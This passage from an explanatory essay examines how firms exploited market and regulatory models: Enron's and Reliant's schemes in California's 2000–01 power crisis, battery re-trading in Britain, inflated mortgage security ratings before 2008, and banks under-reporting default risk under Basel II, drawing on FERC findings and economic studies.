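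The evidence of intent is unusually good. In March 2001 an Enron employee emailed colleagues about a new route between southern and northern California and warned them that Powerex would copy it if it found out. "We do not want anybody else to know about the path," the employee wrote. Jeffrey Richter, who managed Enron's short-term California trading desk, pleaded guilty in 2003 and admitted that he and others had filed false schedules to make transmission lines look congested and collect payments they would not otherwise have received.

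Attempts to manipulate the market did not always succeed. Enron paid $3.6 million for rights to a large share of the congestion charges on one of the main links between northern and southern California, and collected about $33 million on that link in July and August 2000 alone. Its traders tried to raise the charges by overstating demand in the south and understating it in the north, a strategy called Load Shift. FERC's staff concluded that this generally failed because the utilities' own bids usually set the charge. The false schedules therefore did not cause the ninefold return, though the two facts alone might suggest that they did.

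### How one gas trader could affect the price of electricity

Much of California's electricity came from gas-fired plants, especially when demand was high. Topock, Arizona, where an interstate pipeline meets southern California's network, was an important place to buy gas. Enron was the buyer or seller in every trade on its trading platform, EnronOnline, and everyone could see its prices there.

Reliant accounted for nearly half of all spot trades at Topock on this platform between December 2000 and February 2001. It needed a lot of gas for its own power plants and for the city of Los Angeles, but it often bought and sold several times what it needed. On 31 January 2001 it bought 1,010,000 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas and sold 730,000, for a net purchase of 280,000. For half an hour it made a trade about every ten seconds. The price rose from around $12 per million Btu before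 the burst to a peak of $15.30. Other traders saw the price rise but did not know that one company was causing it.

FERC's staff called this "churning" and estimated that it raised the average gas price by $8.54 per million Btu in December 2000 and by $1.69 over the nine months from October. Reliant earned about $9 million from an agreement to offset its purchases from Enron against its sales. The staff attributed another $18 million to Reliant's side bets on the gas price.

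These estimates come from a statistical comparison that controls for other influences on the price. The staff acknowledged that the comparison can't by itself prove that churning raised prices, since Reliant may have traded most on days when gas was scarce anyway. They were persuaded partly because the price barely moved on busy days when Reliant didn't churn. But gas was in fact scarce, because an explosion in August 2000 had reduced the capacity of the main pipeline. When demand fell in early January by slightly less than the lost capacity, the difference between prices in California and in the gas fields of the Southwest dropped from $7.25 to $2.20. Churning probably raised the December price a good deal, but the estimate of $8.54 is less precise than it looks. Churning broke no explicit rule, because FERC's regulations on gas sales didn't mention it.

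The Topock price affected other contracts across the region because traders used published indexes to settle them. Prices on EnronOnline and in the newsletter *Gas Daily* moved almost perfectly together. The indexes were also vulnerable because their publishers relied on traders to report their own deals. Five large companies admitted that their employees had supplied false information, including invented trades and altered prices.

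In July 2001 FERC set out how to calculate refunds for electricity sold between October 2000 and June 2001. It wanted to estimate the price that a competitive market would have produced, and used the formula

electricity price = fuel needed per megawatt-hour by the least efficient plant running × published spot price of gas.

Every seller would be entitled to this price, including those with more efficient plants. The staff gave the example of a market in which the least efficient plant needs 15 million Btu per megawatt-hour and a typical one needs 10 million:

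| Gas price, per million Btu | Electricity price under the formula | Typical plant's fuel cost | What the typical plant keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $75 | $50 | $25 |
| $20 | $300 | $200 | $100 |
| $60 | $900 | $600 | $300 |

With these figures, adding $8.54 to the price of gas adds $128 to the price of every megawatt-hour, including those from dams, which burn no gas. The judge in the refund case used a lower fuel requirement, averaging about 12.3 million Btu, which gives an increase of $105. A higher calculated price meant smaller refunds for California's buyers.

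The formula could hardly have motivated gas trades made the previous December, because it didn't exist yet. During the crisis, plants that paid more for gas bid more for their electricity, and the most expensive accepted bid set the price for everyone. Power companies had little reason to resist high gas prices, since they could pass them on.

Power companies defended the published gas prices as the ones they had paid. The staff replied that the companies' contracts were tied to the indexes, so the match was not evidence that the indexes were sound. The staff proposed calculating the electricity price from gas prices in the producing regions plus the cost of transport. That sum averaged $6.39, compared with a spot price of $13.42 in southern California, and using it would cut the formula's result from $201 to $96. Companies that had paid more for gas could recover the extra cost separately,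 but without earning a profit on it. Critics objected that the proposal ignored real scarcity, and the staff conceded that they could not separate scarcity from manipulation.

### Who was to blame?

FERC's staff found significant manipulation but named supply shortfalls and a "fatally flawed market design" as the root causes of the crisis. Low rainfall had reduced hydroelectric output in the Northwest by 14%, and California's power plants burned 44% more gas between May and October 2000 than in the same months of 1999. Most customers paid fixed prices, so they had no reason to use less. The staff found no evidence that the schemes in Enron's memoranda had contributed to the blackouts.

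Kleit, who disclosed that Enron had once employed him as an expert in Louisiana, puts more of the blame on the rules and on the utilities. He argues that Enron was one of many firms exploiting a bad design. Enron controlled less than a tenth of the state's generating capacity and made about 28% of the Ricochet trades, and FERC's main enforcement order named more than 40 companies. Kleit considers the utilities the most obvious manipulators, because their false demand figures lowered the price of most of their purchases and raised it only on the smaller remainder. FERC agreed that this broke the rules but saw no profits to confiscate, since the aim was to reduce prices, while Kleit counts the money the utilities avoided losing as a gain.

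Kleit is persuasive about Fat Boy, which partly offset the utilities' false figures. FERC later accepted that the practice had helped make the grid more reliable. He is much less persuasive about Death Star, which he calls "a complicated form of stealing". He doubts that it counts as manipulation because he defines manipulation as profiting from a change in price, but a company can exploit a payment rule without changing any price. He also reports that about 30 other traders used congestion schemes, which makes Enron less exceptional, but its schedules were still dishonest.

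The market design had the same weaknesses in 1999, when prices were low. The shortage made those weaknesses expensive by widening the differences between prices and leaving the ISO in urgent need of supply. It is unknown how much manipulation then added to electricity prices. Kleit's supply-and-demand example suggests that a fourfold rise in the price of gas could have raised the price of electricity from $50 to $140 even in a competitive market, though manipulation may have contributed to the rise in gas prices.

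### What the later rules changed

In December 2000 FERC stopped requiring the utilities to trade through the Power Exchange and introduced penalties for understating demand. The exchange closed the following month. By June 2001 California was arranging about 98% of its electricity in advance, and by September the average price had fallen to about $51. Kleit credits the recovery to rain, cheaper gas, lower demand and new power plants.

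Congress banned manipulation of wholesale electricity and gas markets in 2005 and raised the maximum penalty to $1 million per violation per day. In 2009 California replaced its zonal prices with separate prices at thousands of points on the grid, a system known as nodal pricing. A plant behind a full transmission line now generally receives a low price, which removes most of the profit from the basic congestion game.

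Several American grid operators now also allow "virtual" trading, which Kleit compares to an Enron strategy called Get Shorty. Enron's traders sold the ISO reserve capacity that they didn't have, hoping to buy it back at a lower price before delivery. A virtual trader bets openly on the difference between day-ahead and real-time prices and doesn't need to pretend to have a plant or a customer.

### Great Britain's batteries

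Great Britain still has a single wholesale price for the whole country. Ministers considered dividing the market into zones but decided against it, according to the UK government's *Review of electricity market arrangements (REMA) summer update 2025* (2025).

Scotland often has more wind power than the lines to England can carry. Most generators have a right to send out their full capacity whether or not the lines have room, and to be compensated if the operator stops them. The operator therefore pays Scottish wind farms to turn down and gas plants in England and Wales to start. The energy regulator Ofgem reports in *Repetitive Re-trading (RRT) by electricity storage in transmission constraint periods* (2026) that managing overloaded lines cost about £0.4 billion in 2018/19 and £1.7 billion in 2024/25.

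Batteries and pumped-storage plants can profit from congestion repeatedly with the same electricity, because they keep their stored energy when they stand down, whereas a wind farm loses the wind. Suppose a Scottish battery sells a megawatt-hour for £60. The line is full, so the battery pays the operator £50 to be let off delivering and keeps £10. It then sells the same megawatt-hour for a later half-hour, and repeats this until the line clears. Each time, the operator also has to buy a replacement from a gas plant. If that costs £90, the operator loses £40 for every £10 the battery earns. The country would do better if the battery charged during those hours and absorbed some of the surplus wind power.

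Ofgem describes re-trading as a consequence of the market's design, since storage owners are expected to follow the national price. The head of the British Hydropower Association also blames the market's design, according to Traders Union's *Britain power market flaw adds £99mn to consumer bills*. Many batteries use algorithms to decide when to trade, and these can find the profitable pattern without anyone identifying the gap. Some owners also have other reasons to discharge, such as a reservoir about to overflow. The grid operator counts a sale as possible re-trading if a storage unit increases its planned output within a few hours of being told to stand down, and the operator then has to stop it again. This test does not establish the owner's motive.

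A licence condition already governs the prices that generators bid when lines are full. Tighter limits on those bids would probably leave most of the cost of re-trading in place, because Ofgem finds that it comes mainly from buying replacement electricity. The cost may well rise as Britain adds batteries. Battery capacity grew from about 1 gigawatt in 2020 to 7 in 2026, and the government wants at least 23 by 2030.

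## Ratings of mortgage securities before 2008

California's grid operator paid companies based on schedules the companies had written themselves. Credit rating agencies had a similar weakness before 2008. They used models to grade mortgage securities, and the banks that assembled the securities chose which loans to include.

A credit rating grades a debt by how likely the borrower is to repay it, with AAA as the highest grade. Ratings helped determine what sellers of debt were paid, because some investors could buy only highly rated debt, and banks needed only half as much capital for AAA debt as for other investment-grade debt. Structured products are securities built from pools of loans and other debts. About 60% of them worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate issues, according to *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009).

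The agencies estimated the risk of new loans from the record of older loans with similar features. That works only if nobody chooses the new loans with the rating model in mind.

### From risky loans to AAA securities

A bank that wants to sell mortgages to investors first pools a large number of them. If the investors simply shared the repayments, each would hold a claim as risky as the average loan. Instead, the bank sells claims ranked by priority, called tranches. The junior tranche absorbs the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only once the junior one is worthless.

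Coval and colleagues give an example with two bonds. Each pays $1, or nothing if it defaults, which happens with probability 10%. The junior claim pays $1 only if both bonds pay, and the senior claim pays $1 unless both default. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails with probability 10% × 10%, or 1%. If the bonds always default together, it fails 10% of the time and pooling has achieved nothing. In general, if each bond defaults with probability p and the correlation between defaults is ρ, the senior claim fails with probability

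p² + ρp(1 − p).

| Correlation between defaults | Senior claim fails if p = 10% | Senior claim fails if p = 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 8.6% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 15.0% |

Suppose an agency's model assumes independent defaults with p = 10%, and investors trust it. Ignoring interest, they will pay 99 cents for the senior claim. An issuer finds two bonds that meet the agency's criteria but really have p = 15% and a correlation of 0.2. Bond traders know this, so the pair costs only $1.70. The senior claim is really worth 95.2 cents, so its model gap is 3.8 cents. If the issuer sells the junior claim for its true value of 74.8 cents, the issuer's profit equals the gap. Each bond is 50% more likely to default than the model assumes, but the senior claim is almost five times as likely to default.

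Correlation between defaults also benefits whoever keeps the junior claim, at the senior investor's expense. With p = 10%, the junior claim pays 81% of the time if defaults are independent and 85.5% of the time if their correlation is 0.5, because more of the defaults happen together.

Real rating models apply the same reasoning to much larger pools. In each simulated future, the model draws correlated random numbers, one for each loan, and counts a loan as defaulting if its number falls below a threshold. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often the pool suffers losses of each size. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, describe how an agency turns the result into a rating. Fitch, for example, allowed a seven-year AAA tranche a default probability of up to 0.08%. If a pool loses more than 30% of its value in only 0.08% of simulated futures,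 the safest 70% of it can be rated AAA.

Issuers often repeated the process. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a set of tranches backed by a pool of debts, and many CDOs held tranches of earlier mortgage securities. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5% chance of defaulting within five years. They then combined the middle tranches of the 40 pools into a second round of securities, whose middle tranche earned a AAA rating. When they raised the bonds' default probability to 10%, that tranche lost half its expected payoff and its rating fell below the lowest grade on the scale, while the senior tranches from the first round lost only 0.01%. An issuer looking for the largest model gap would therefore find it in repackaged tranches. Such "structured" assets made up 2.6% of the collateral in CDOs in 1998 and 55% in 2006.

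The fragility of these mortgage securities is not evidence that anyone exploited it, because an honest mistake about default rates would have done the same damage.

### Loans that looked good on paper

Subprime mortgages are loans to people with weak credit records. Investors who bought these loans could see the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the house price and the terms of the contract. A loan officer could find out more, such as whether the borrower's job was at risk or the appraiser had inflated the value of the house. These extra checks save money for a bank that keeps its loans, but a bank that sells them gets a price that depends only on the recorded facts, so it pays for the checks and loses a sale if they reveal a problem.

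In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2009), Rajan, Seru and Vig studied subprime loans that lenders sold into securities between 1997 and 2006. Over those years, the share of new subprime loans sold this way rose from about 30% to almost 85%. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006, which suggests that lenders had largely stopped using anything else to set rates.

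The same three economists fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and applied it to later ones. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted within two years, while the model had predicted about 6%. They also tried a model refitted every year with the latest data, then added house prices to it.

| Defaults above prediction, in percentage points | Loans made in 2005 | Loans made in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
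| Model fitted to 1997–2000 | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Model refitted every year | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted model with house prices added | 4.9 | 6.1 |

The last version used the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after the loan, which no forecaster could have known. Its error was still about half that of the refitted model. Some of the remaining error may also be due to house prices, because the model was fitted mostly to data from years when prices rose and could have underestimated the effect of a fall.

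If lenders had stopped collecting unrecorded information, the model's errors should be largest where that information matters most, as with "low-documentation" loans, whose borrowers gave no proof of their income. For loans made from 2003 onwards, the errors were substantially larger for these borrowers than for those with full documentation, although both groups lived in largely the same areas. The economists also tested the method on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, when lenders sold fewer of their loans, and the average error was close to zero.

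In the published version of the paper (2015), they describe the incentive more bluntly: lenders gained by making loans that scored well on the reported facts, even when unreported facts showed that the borrower was a worse risk. However, a lender that hides bad news about a borrower and one that never asks for it look the same in these data, though only the first is choosing loans because of the gap between the model and reality.

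Default models can also fail when few lenders are selling loans to private investors. *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) tested standard and machine-learning models on American mortgages made between 2004 and 2016. The models were often very inaccurate for loans made in years other than those used to fit them, including years after 2008, when private securitisation had almost disappeared. Kiefer and Mayock attribute this to changes in how borrowers' recorded features relate to later events, such as a fall in house prices. A large prediction error is therefore weak evidence that lenders were choosing loans to suit the model. The difference between low- and full-documentation loans is harder to explain by such changes.

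### The 620 cutoff

FICO, the most common American credit score, mostly runs from 500 to 800. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, advised caution with borrowers who scored below 620. Borrowers with scores of 619 and 621 are almost equally good risks, but a lender that expected to sell the 621 borrower's loan more easily had less reason to look into that borrower.

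In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2008), Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues examined more than a million subprime loans made between 2001 and 2006. Among low-documentation loans, securities contained about twice as many loans to borrowers with credit scores just above 620 as to borrowers just below it. Interest rates and loan-to-value ratios were similar for both groups. The loans just above 620 should have been very slightly safer, but they defaulted 10% to 25% more often. About 5% of these loans defaulted within two years, so the increase was only about half a percentage point to one point.

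Loans with full documentation had a different cutoff, a credit score of 600. Twice as many loans went into securities just above that cutoff as just below it, but the default rates of the two groups were not significantly different. This fits the theory, because a lender with proof of a borrower's income has less left to find out about the borrower.

Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, accept that lenders checked borrowers less carefully above the 620 credit score cutoff but dispute the reason. The original data contained only loans that lenders had sold, so it was impossible to tell whether a loan at 621 was more likely to be sold than one at 619. Bubb and Kaufman used data that included loans the banks had kept, and found that the number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620 but the share of loans sold did not. They argue that lenders were following Fannie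 Mae's and Freddie Mac's instructions to examine weaker applicants more closely, often through software with the cutoff built in. Lenders still treated borrowers differently at the cutoff in 2008 and 2009, after private buyers had left the market.

Keys, Seru and Vig, three members of the original team, replied in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012) with data that also included bank-held loans. They again found an effect on low-documentation subprime loans, and argued that the time it takes to sell a loan matters as well as the chance of selling it. Bubb and Kaufman had already objected to singling out these loans, because deciding how much paperwork to demand is itself part of how a lender checks borrowers.

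The cutoff is good evidence that lenders checked borrowers less when their scores were above it, but much weaker evidence that they did so because they could sell the loans. Even if the original interpretation is right, an extra percentage point of defaults is small compared with the errors of 15 to 25 points for loans made in 2006. But comparing borrowers with neighbouring scores can't measure a decline in checking that affected every borrower, so the total effect could have been larger.

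### Choosing an agency

Issuers paid for their own ratings and could choose who provided them. According to Griffin and Tang, issuers also had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they often knew the likely result before they applied. If an issuer and an agency couldn't agree, the issuer could pay a small fee to break the contract and use another agency's rating. The agency often had to rate a pool before it was complete, based on the expected features of its contents.

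An issuer that shops for the most generous rating can get an inflated one even if every agency is honest. If three agencies make unbiased, independent errors, the most generous of their estimates will be too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, an effect called the optimizer's curse. The agencies used similar models, so their errors were probably correlated and the gain from shopping smaller. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *Credit Rating Crisis*, found that CDO tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, and that their downgrades were more severe. Shopping would produce this pattern, but issuers may also have had other reasons to seek a single rating for a weak deal.

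An agency that fears losing business can also relax its own standards, which *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) calls catering. Catering doesn't require a flaw in the model, because the agency can depart from the model's result.

Griffin and Tang studied 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from one of the three big rating agencies that included how much of each CDO its model would allow to be AAA. The actual AAA share was larger in 84% of cases, and on average it exceeded the model's figure by 12.1 percentage points. The agency added 26.8 points to the CDOs with the lowest AAA shares under the model, which averaged 42.6%, and almost nothing to those with the highest.

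Deals with larger increases over the model's results later suffered worse downgrades, which is the opposite of what good corrections would produce. The manager's experience, insurance and other protections didn't explain the increases either. Without this evidence, the pattern could have been innocent, because a sensible committee correcting random errors in the model would also have raised the lowest results the most.

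The agency also failed to apply its own definition of AAA. Of the AAA tranches issued before April 2007, only 1.4% met its published limit on default probability, and most met only the limit for AA. Griffin and Tang calculate that under the agency's model and standards, the AAA tranches would have averaged a BBB rating and investors would have paid about $86 billion less for them. Fewer than half of these CDOs held mainly mortgage-backed securities, and many held company loans, so the $86 billion doesn't measure what buyers of mortgage debt lost.

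### Did the insiders believe the ratings?

The main rival explanation is that nearly everyone was too optimistic about house prices. In *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, Foote, Gerardi and Willen reject the popular story that people inside the financial industry deceived borrowers and investors. They argue that both groups made reasonable decisions given their beliefs about house prices, which turned out to be far too optimistic. If prices keep rising, a borrower who can't make the payments can sell the house and repay the loan, so it hardly matters whether anyone has checked the borrower's income.

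The losses of the firms that made and sold these securities support this view, because firms that knew their products were bad would presumably have kept fewer of them. By October 2008, according to Benmelech and Dlugosz, Citigroup had written off $34.1 billion on CDOs backed by mortgages and similar debts, the insurer AIG $33.2 billion and Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion. Merrill had underwritten 30 AAA tranches of such CDOs in 2007, and by then rating agencies had cut 27 of them to "junk".

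Fitch was also open about its models' assumption that house prices would keep rising. In March 2007 an investment firm, First Pacific Advisors, asked the agency what would happen to its mortgage ratings if house prices fell by 1% to 2% for an extended period. Fitch replied that its models would "break down completely". It seems to have thought such a fall unlikely, but an issuer who doubted that prices would keep rising could have used that answer as a guide to which loans were riskier than the models estimated.

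Much of the evidence fits both accounts. For example, optimistic and cynical lenders would both neglect to check borrowers. House prices clearly account for much of the damage, since adding them to Rajan and colleagues' refitted model cut its error for 2006 loans from 15.1 points to 6.1.

National house prices didn't fall below their level of two years earlier until August 2007, so falling prices can't explain why so many loans made in 2003 and 2004 defaulted within two years, or why the model did worse on those with low documentation. Shared optimism about housing also doesn't explain the signs of falsified borrower information that Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil found in low-documentation loans at a major mortgage bank, or why an agency would label tranches AAA when they met only its limit for AA. These findings suggest that some people were exploiting the ratings as well as believing in rising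 prices, but they don't give a reliable figure for how much of the loss exploitation and optimism each caused.

A bank's losses are also a poor guide to what its employees knew, because the employees had already earned their bonuses. Coval and colleagues quote a December 2006 email in which a manager at a rating agency hoped that he and his co-workers would be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters". The US Securities and Exchange Commission found it while examining more than two million emails, only a few of which were as embarrassing.

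## Bank capital rules: telling strategic reporting from honest error

Banks that assembled mortgage securities had to satisfy a rating agency's model, but since 2007 the largest banks have been able to use their own models to satisfy regulators about the loans they hold. The less risk a bank reports from its model, the less of its shareholders' money it has to use to fund each loan. The rules assume that banks report the risk they believe is there, even when a lower number would save them money.

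The best evidence on these loan models is statistical. There are no traders' emails like Enron's, so the case is a good test of how well researchers can tell exploitation from honest error using statistics alone.

### How a default estimate becomes a capital requirement

A bank's capital absorbs losses before its depositors or their insurer lose anything. Under the first Basel accord, a 1988 international agreement, regulators multiplied each asset by a fixed risk weight and required capital equal to 8% of the total. Company loans had a weight of 100%, so a €100 million loan needed €8 million of capital, whether the borrower was thriving or nearly bankrupt.

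The Basel II accord let banks choose between a standard approach, which kept the fixed weight for most company loans, and the internal ratings-based approach. Under the second, the weight depends on the bank's own estimate of the probability that the borrower will default within a year. In the "advanced" version the bank also estimates how much it would lose after a default. Supervisors have to approve each model. The capital required per euro lent is

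K = LGD × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + √ρ Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − ρ)) − PD] × m.

PD is the probability of default, and LGD is the share of the loan lost in a default, normally 45% if the bank doesn't estimate it. ρ measures how closely borrowers' fortunes move together, Φ is the normal distribution function and m adjusts for the length of the loan. The first term in the square brackets is the default rate in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse. That rate is 14.0% for a PD of 1% and 9.8% for a PD of 0.5%. The formula subtracts PD because banks are supposed to cover ordinary losses in other ways.

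The risk weight is 12.5 × K. The Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019) tabulates the results, and for loans to large companies they include:

| Estimated probability of default | Risk weight | Capital for a €100 million loan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 19.7% | €1.6 million |
| 0.1% | 29.7% | €2.4 million |
| 0.5% | 69.6% | €5.6 million |
| 1% | 92.3% | €7.4 million |
| 2% | 114.9% | €9.2 million |

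A bank that lowers its estimate from 1% to 0.5% saves €1.8 million of capital. A reduction of a given size saves the most capital for the safest borrowers. Lowering an estimate by 0.05 percentage points saves about €0.8 million if it started at 0.1%, but only about €0.1 million if it started at 1%.

### German loans, 2008 to 2012

*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) is the most detailed study of how banks used this freedom. It uses the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of 1,603 banks, 45 adopted the new approach, and these made about half of the loans.

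Supervisors approved models one portfolio at a time, so for several years banks had some loans under the new approach and others waiting for approval. They reported default estimates for both, but only the estimates for approved portfolios affected their capital requirements. The waiting portfolios therefore show what the same banks reported when low estimates did not yet reduce the capital they had to hold.

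For loans under the new approach, banks predicted on average that 1.8% would default within a year, and 2.6% did. For loans still waiting for approval, they predicted 2.6%, and 2.2% defaulted. Germany's recession in 2008 and 2009 probably doesn't explain this difference, although a recession can make any model fitted to better years look too optimistic. In 2008, banks predicted a default rate of 2.7% for the loans waiting for approval, close to the actual 2.6%, but for loans under the new approach they predicted 1.5%, about half the actual 3.1%. The models for loans under the new approach still predicted too few defaults in 2012, well into the recovery.

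The two kinds of portfolio might have contained different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues looked at firms that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, with one loan in an approved portfolio and the other in a waiting one. Both banks were estimating the same firm's chance of default, but the estimates that counted towards capital were 22% to 29% lower.

If the banks had used actual default rates instead of their own estimates, the unsecured part of the approved loans would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%. Taxpayers or creditors lose money from this shortfall only if a bank fails, but the banks benefit every year. If equity costs a bank five percentage points a year more than borrowing, replacing €34.7 billion of equity with borrowing saves about €1.7 billion a year. The adopting banks also increased their lending by about 9% relative to the smaller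 banks that stayed with the standard approach.

Behn and colleagues think the banks "optimized" their requirements, but they don't accuse them of fraud.

### Separating strategy from mistakes

Supervisors can check a model with a backtest, which compares predicted defaults with actual ones, but a backtest of a single model often misses errors. Suppose a bank has 500 borrowers and reports a default probability of 0.5% when the truth is 1%. The supervisor expects 2.5 defaults a year. If the reported probability were accurate, six or more defaults would still occur in about 4% of years. A supervisor who objects only at six or more will detect the understatement in about 38% of years. That calculation assumes defaults are independent. Real defaults cluster in recessions, so the bank can also blame a bad year. Pooling data from 45 banks, as the German study did, makes the error unmistakable but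 does not show what caused it.

#### Different banks, same borrower

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared different banks' default estimates for the same loan, which doesn't require waiting for defaults. American banks often share large loans, and those adopting Basel II had to report their own estimates for each loan. Among 15 banks between 2010 and 2013, one bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median for the same loan and another's averaged 69% above it.

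Disagreement between banks about the risk of the same loan is weak evidence of strategic reporting. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, links it to differences in banks' models and private information as well as to their incentives. Banks with lower capital ratios also reported lower risk, which is stronger evidence. A bank's estimates were 0.07 points lower, relative to other banks' estimates for the same loan, for each percentage point its capital ratio was lower. Under-reporting raises a bank's capital ratio, so it would tend to hide this pattern. The pattern also held within individual banks over time, so a permanently bolder attitude to risk cannot be the whole explanation.

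This comparison can't show which bank is right. If all 15 had skewed their estimates by the same amount, Plosser and Santos would not have detected it. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, when the estimates didn't yet determine their required capital.

#### Errors that grow with the reward

There is no reason to expect honest errors to be larger where they are more profitable. In Germany, the default probabilities that banks used to set their capital requirements were about 30% lower than another bank's estimates for the same firms when the firms had below-median risk, the range where required capital rises steeply with estimated risk. For riskier firms, they were about 12% lower. German banks with less capital also reported lower default probabilities for the same firm than banks with more capital did.

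In the quarter of German loans with the lowest estimated default risk, banks predicted that 0.06% would default and 0.53% did, almost nine times as many. Random error could explain part of this gap, because even an unbiased model would appear to underestimate risk for the loans with its lowest estimates, an effect called the optimizer's curse. But it would also appear to overestimate risk for the loans with its highest estimates, and German loans in the top quarter still defaulted 1.2 times as often as predicted. Random error therefore can't account for the whole pattern.

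In the American study, weak banks shaded their estimates more for riskier borrowers, the opposite of the German result. Plosser and Santos reason that a bank needs a bigger change in the estimate for a riskier borrower to save the same amount of capital. Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, suggests that German supervisors may look for odd probabilities and American supervisors for odd risk weights. But if the shape of the curve can explain either result, neither is strong evidence of strategic reporting. The link with weak capital is more convincing because it runs the same way in both countries.

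Colliard proposes looking at changes from outside the bank, such as a boom in loan demand or a higher capital requirement. Both make under-reporting more profitable, but neither should affect an honest bank's choice of model.

#### Before and after adoption

Behn and colleagues also compared loans that banks made in the 12 months before the 2007 reform with loans they made in the 12 months after it. All of these loans later moved to the new approach. In 2009, default rates exceeded the estimates by 0.8 percentage points more for loans made after the reform than for loans made before it. In 2010, the difference was about one point. In portfolios still waiting to move to the new approach, there was no significant difference between loans from the two periods.

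Risk estimates for existing loans didn't fall when their portfolio moved to the new approach, so the banks don't seem to have lowered them, a change that a supervisor would have noticed. The problem was with new loans. A model relies partly on judgements such as how well a firm is managed, so a loan officer who leaves out bad news gets a lower risk estimate without any change to the model.

The same result can also arise without anyone at the bank intending it. A bank that starts using its model to choose customers will win business mainly from firms whose risk the model underestimates, because other banks will want those firms less. Behn and colleagues accept that they can't rule out this explanation.

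#### Signs of a second model

A bank that sincerely overrates a borrower's creditworthiness should charge that borrower a low interest rate. The German banks instead charged higher rates on loans under the new approach, 8.8% on average against 7.9%. The gap was one to two percentage points between loans to the same firm in the same year.

This suggests that some banks reported one estimate of a borrower's risk to the regulator and used another to set loan prices. Researchers can test for this by checking whether interest rates predict defaults that the reported estimates miss. In Germany, interest rates seemed to predict default better than the reported estimates did. In the American data, the estimates reported by weakly capitalised banks explained less of the variation in loan prices than those reported by stronger banks.

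The price evidence comes closest to showing what the banks knew, but it is also the most limited. German banks don't report interest rates to the register, so the economists inferred them from firms' accounts. That left 1,677 observations for the comparison within firms, against 50,798 for default estimates. A bank may also charge a firm more because the firm has few alternatives. Banks can change prices at any time but need permission to change an approved model, so an honest bank could be stuck with a model it knew was out of date. If this rigidity were the problem, giving banks more discretion should help. But under the advanced approach, which gave them more discretion, risk weights were lower and losses higher, although the sample was too small for a full statistical test.

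Deliberate under-reporting by at least some banks fits these findings better than either innocent explanation. If banks had chosen customers whose risk was underestimated by accident, that would explain the new loans but not their higher prices. Rigid models could explain the prices, but they don't account for why banks short of capital reported the lowest risks. The data can't show who decided to under-report or how much of the €34.7 billion is due to it.

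Leitner and Yilmaz (2017), in *Regulating a Model*, show how forcing banks to hand over every model can backfire. In their example, a bank is considering a project whose value depends on which of four equally likely situations holds. The bank's shareholders gain from some bad projects because creditors bear part of the loss.

| Situation | Project's true value | Value to shareholders |
|---|---|---|
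| 1 | −0.8 | −0.17 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.22 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the regulator will see everything, a detailed model gets the bank permission to invest only in situation 4. The bank does better with a crude model that detects only situation 1. The other three situations are worth slightly more than zero on average, so the regulator approves the project and the bank invests in all three. If the bank may keep a detailed model to itself, it shows the regulator the crude one and uses the detailed one to avoid situation 3, where its shareholders would lose. Society avoids that loss too. With less debt, the bank in the example would build the detailed model even under full inspection. A secret second model is therefore good evidence that a bank is withholding information, but it doesn't show that the public would gain from seizing it.

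### Danielsson's argument

The economist Jon Danielsson argued in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2002) that a risk model breaks down once regulators use it, even if nobody misreports. A model of market risk uses past price movements to estimate how far prices might move, and it assumes that banks' own trades don't affect those movements. That is reasonable while banks hold different assets and react differently. But if a regulator tells every bank to cut its holdings whenever measured risk passes a limit, a fall in prices raises measured risk and the banks all sell at once, which pushes prices down further and raises measured risk again. The banks' combined sales move prices even though each bank is nearly a price-taker alone, and data from calmer times don't show this effect.

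Danielsson, Goodhart and five other academics criticised the draft of Basel II in 2001. Their argument is strongest for assets that banks trade every day. A company's chance of default depends less directly on what banks do, although a general cut in lending can bankrupt firms.

In the German loan data, the approved models still distinguished between borrowers who would default and those who wouldn't, slightly better than the models awaiting approval did. But the level of their estimates, which determines total capital, was wrong. Even so, Behn and colleagues doubt that regulators could solve the problem by writing the models themselves, because banks would adapt their lending to those models too.

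### Simple rules, floors and their own gaps

Under a flat capital charge, a bank gains nothing by skewing its estimates. The German figures give a rough comparison, in billions of euros, for the unsecured part of the loans under the new approach. The last column applies the old 8% charge to the same loans.

| Reported probability of default | Loans | Capital on reported estimates | Capital on actual defaults | Capital at a flat 8% |
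|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1% | 580 | 10.8 | 35.1 | 46.4 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 147 | 5.8 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 121 | 8.0 | 11.4 | 9.7 |
| Over 1.1% | 156 | 21.1 | 22.3 | 12.5 |
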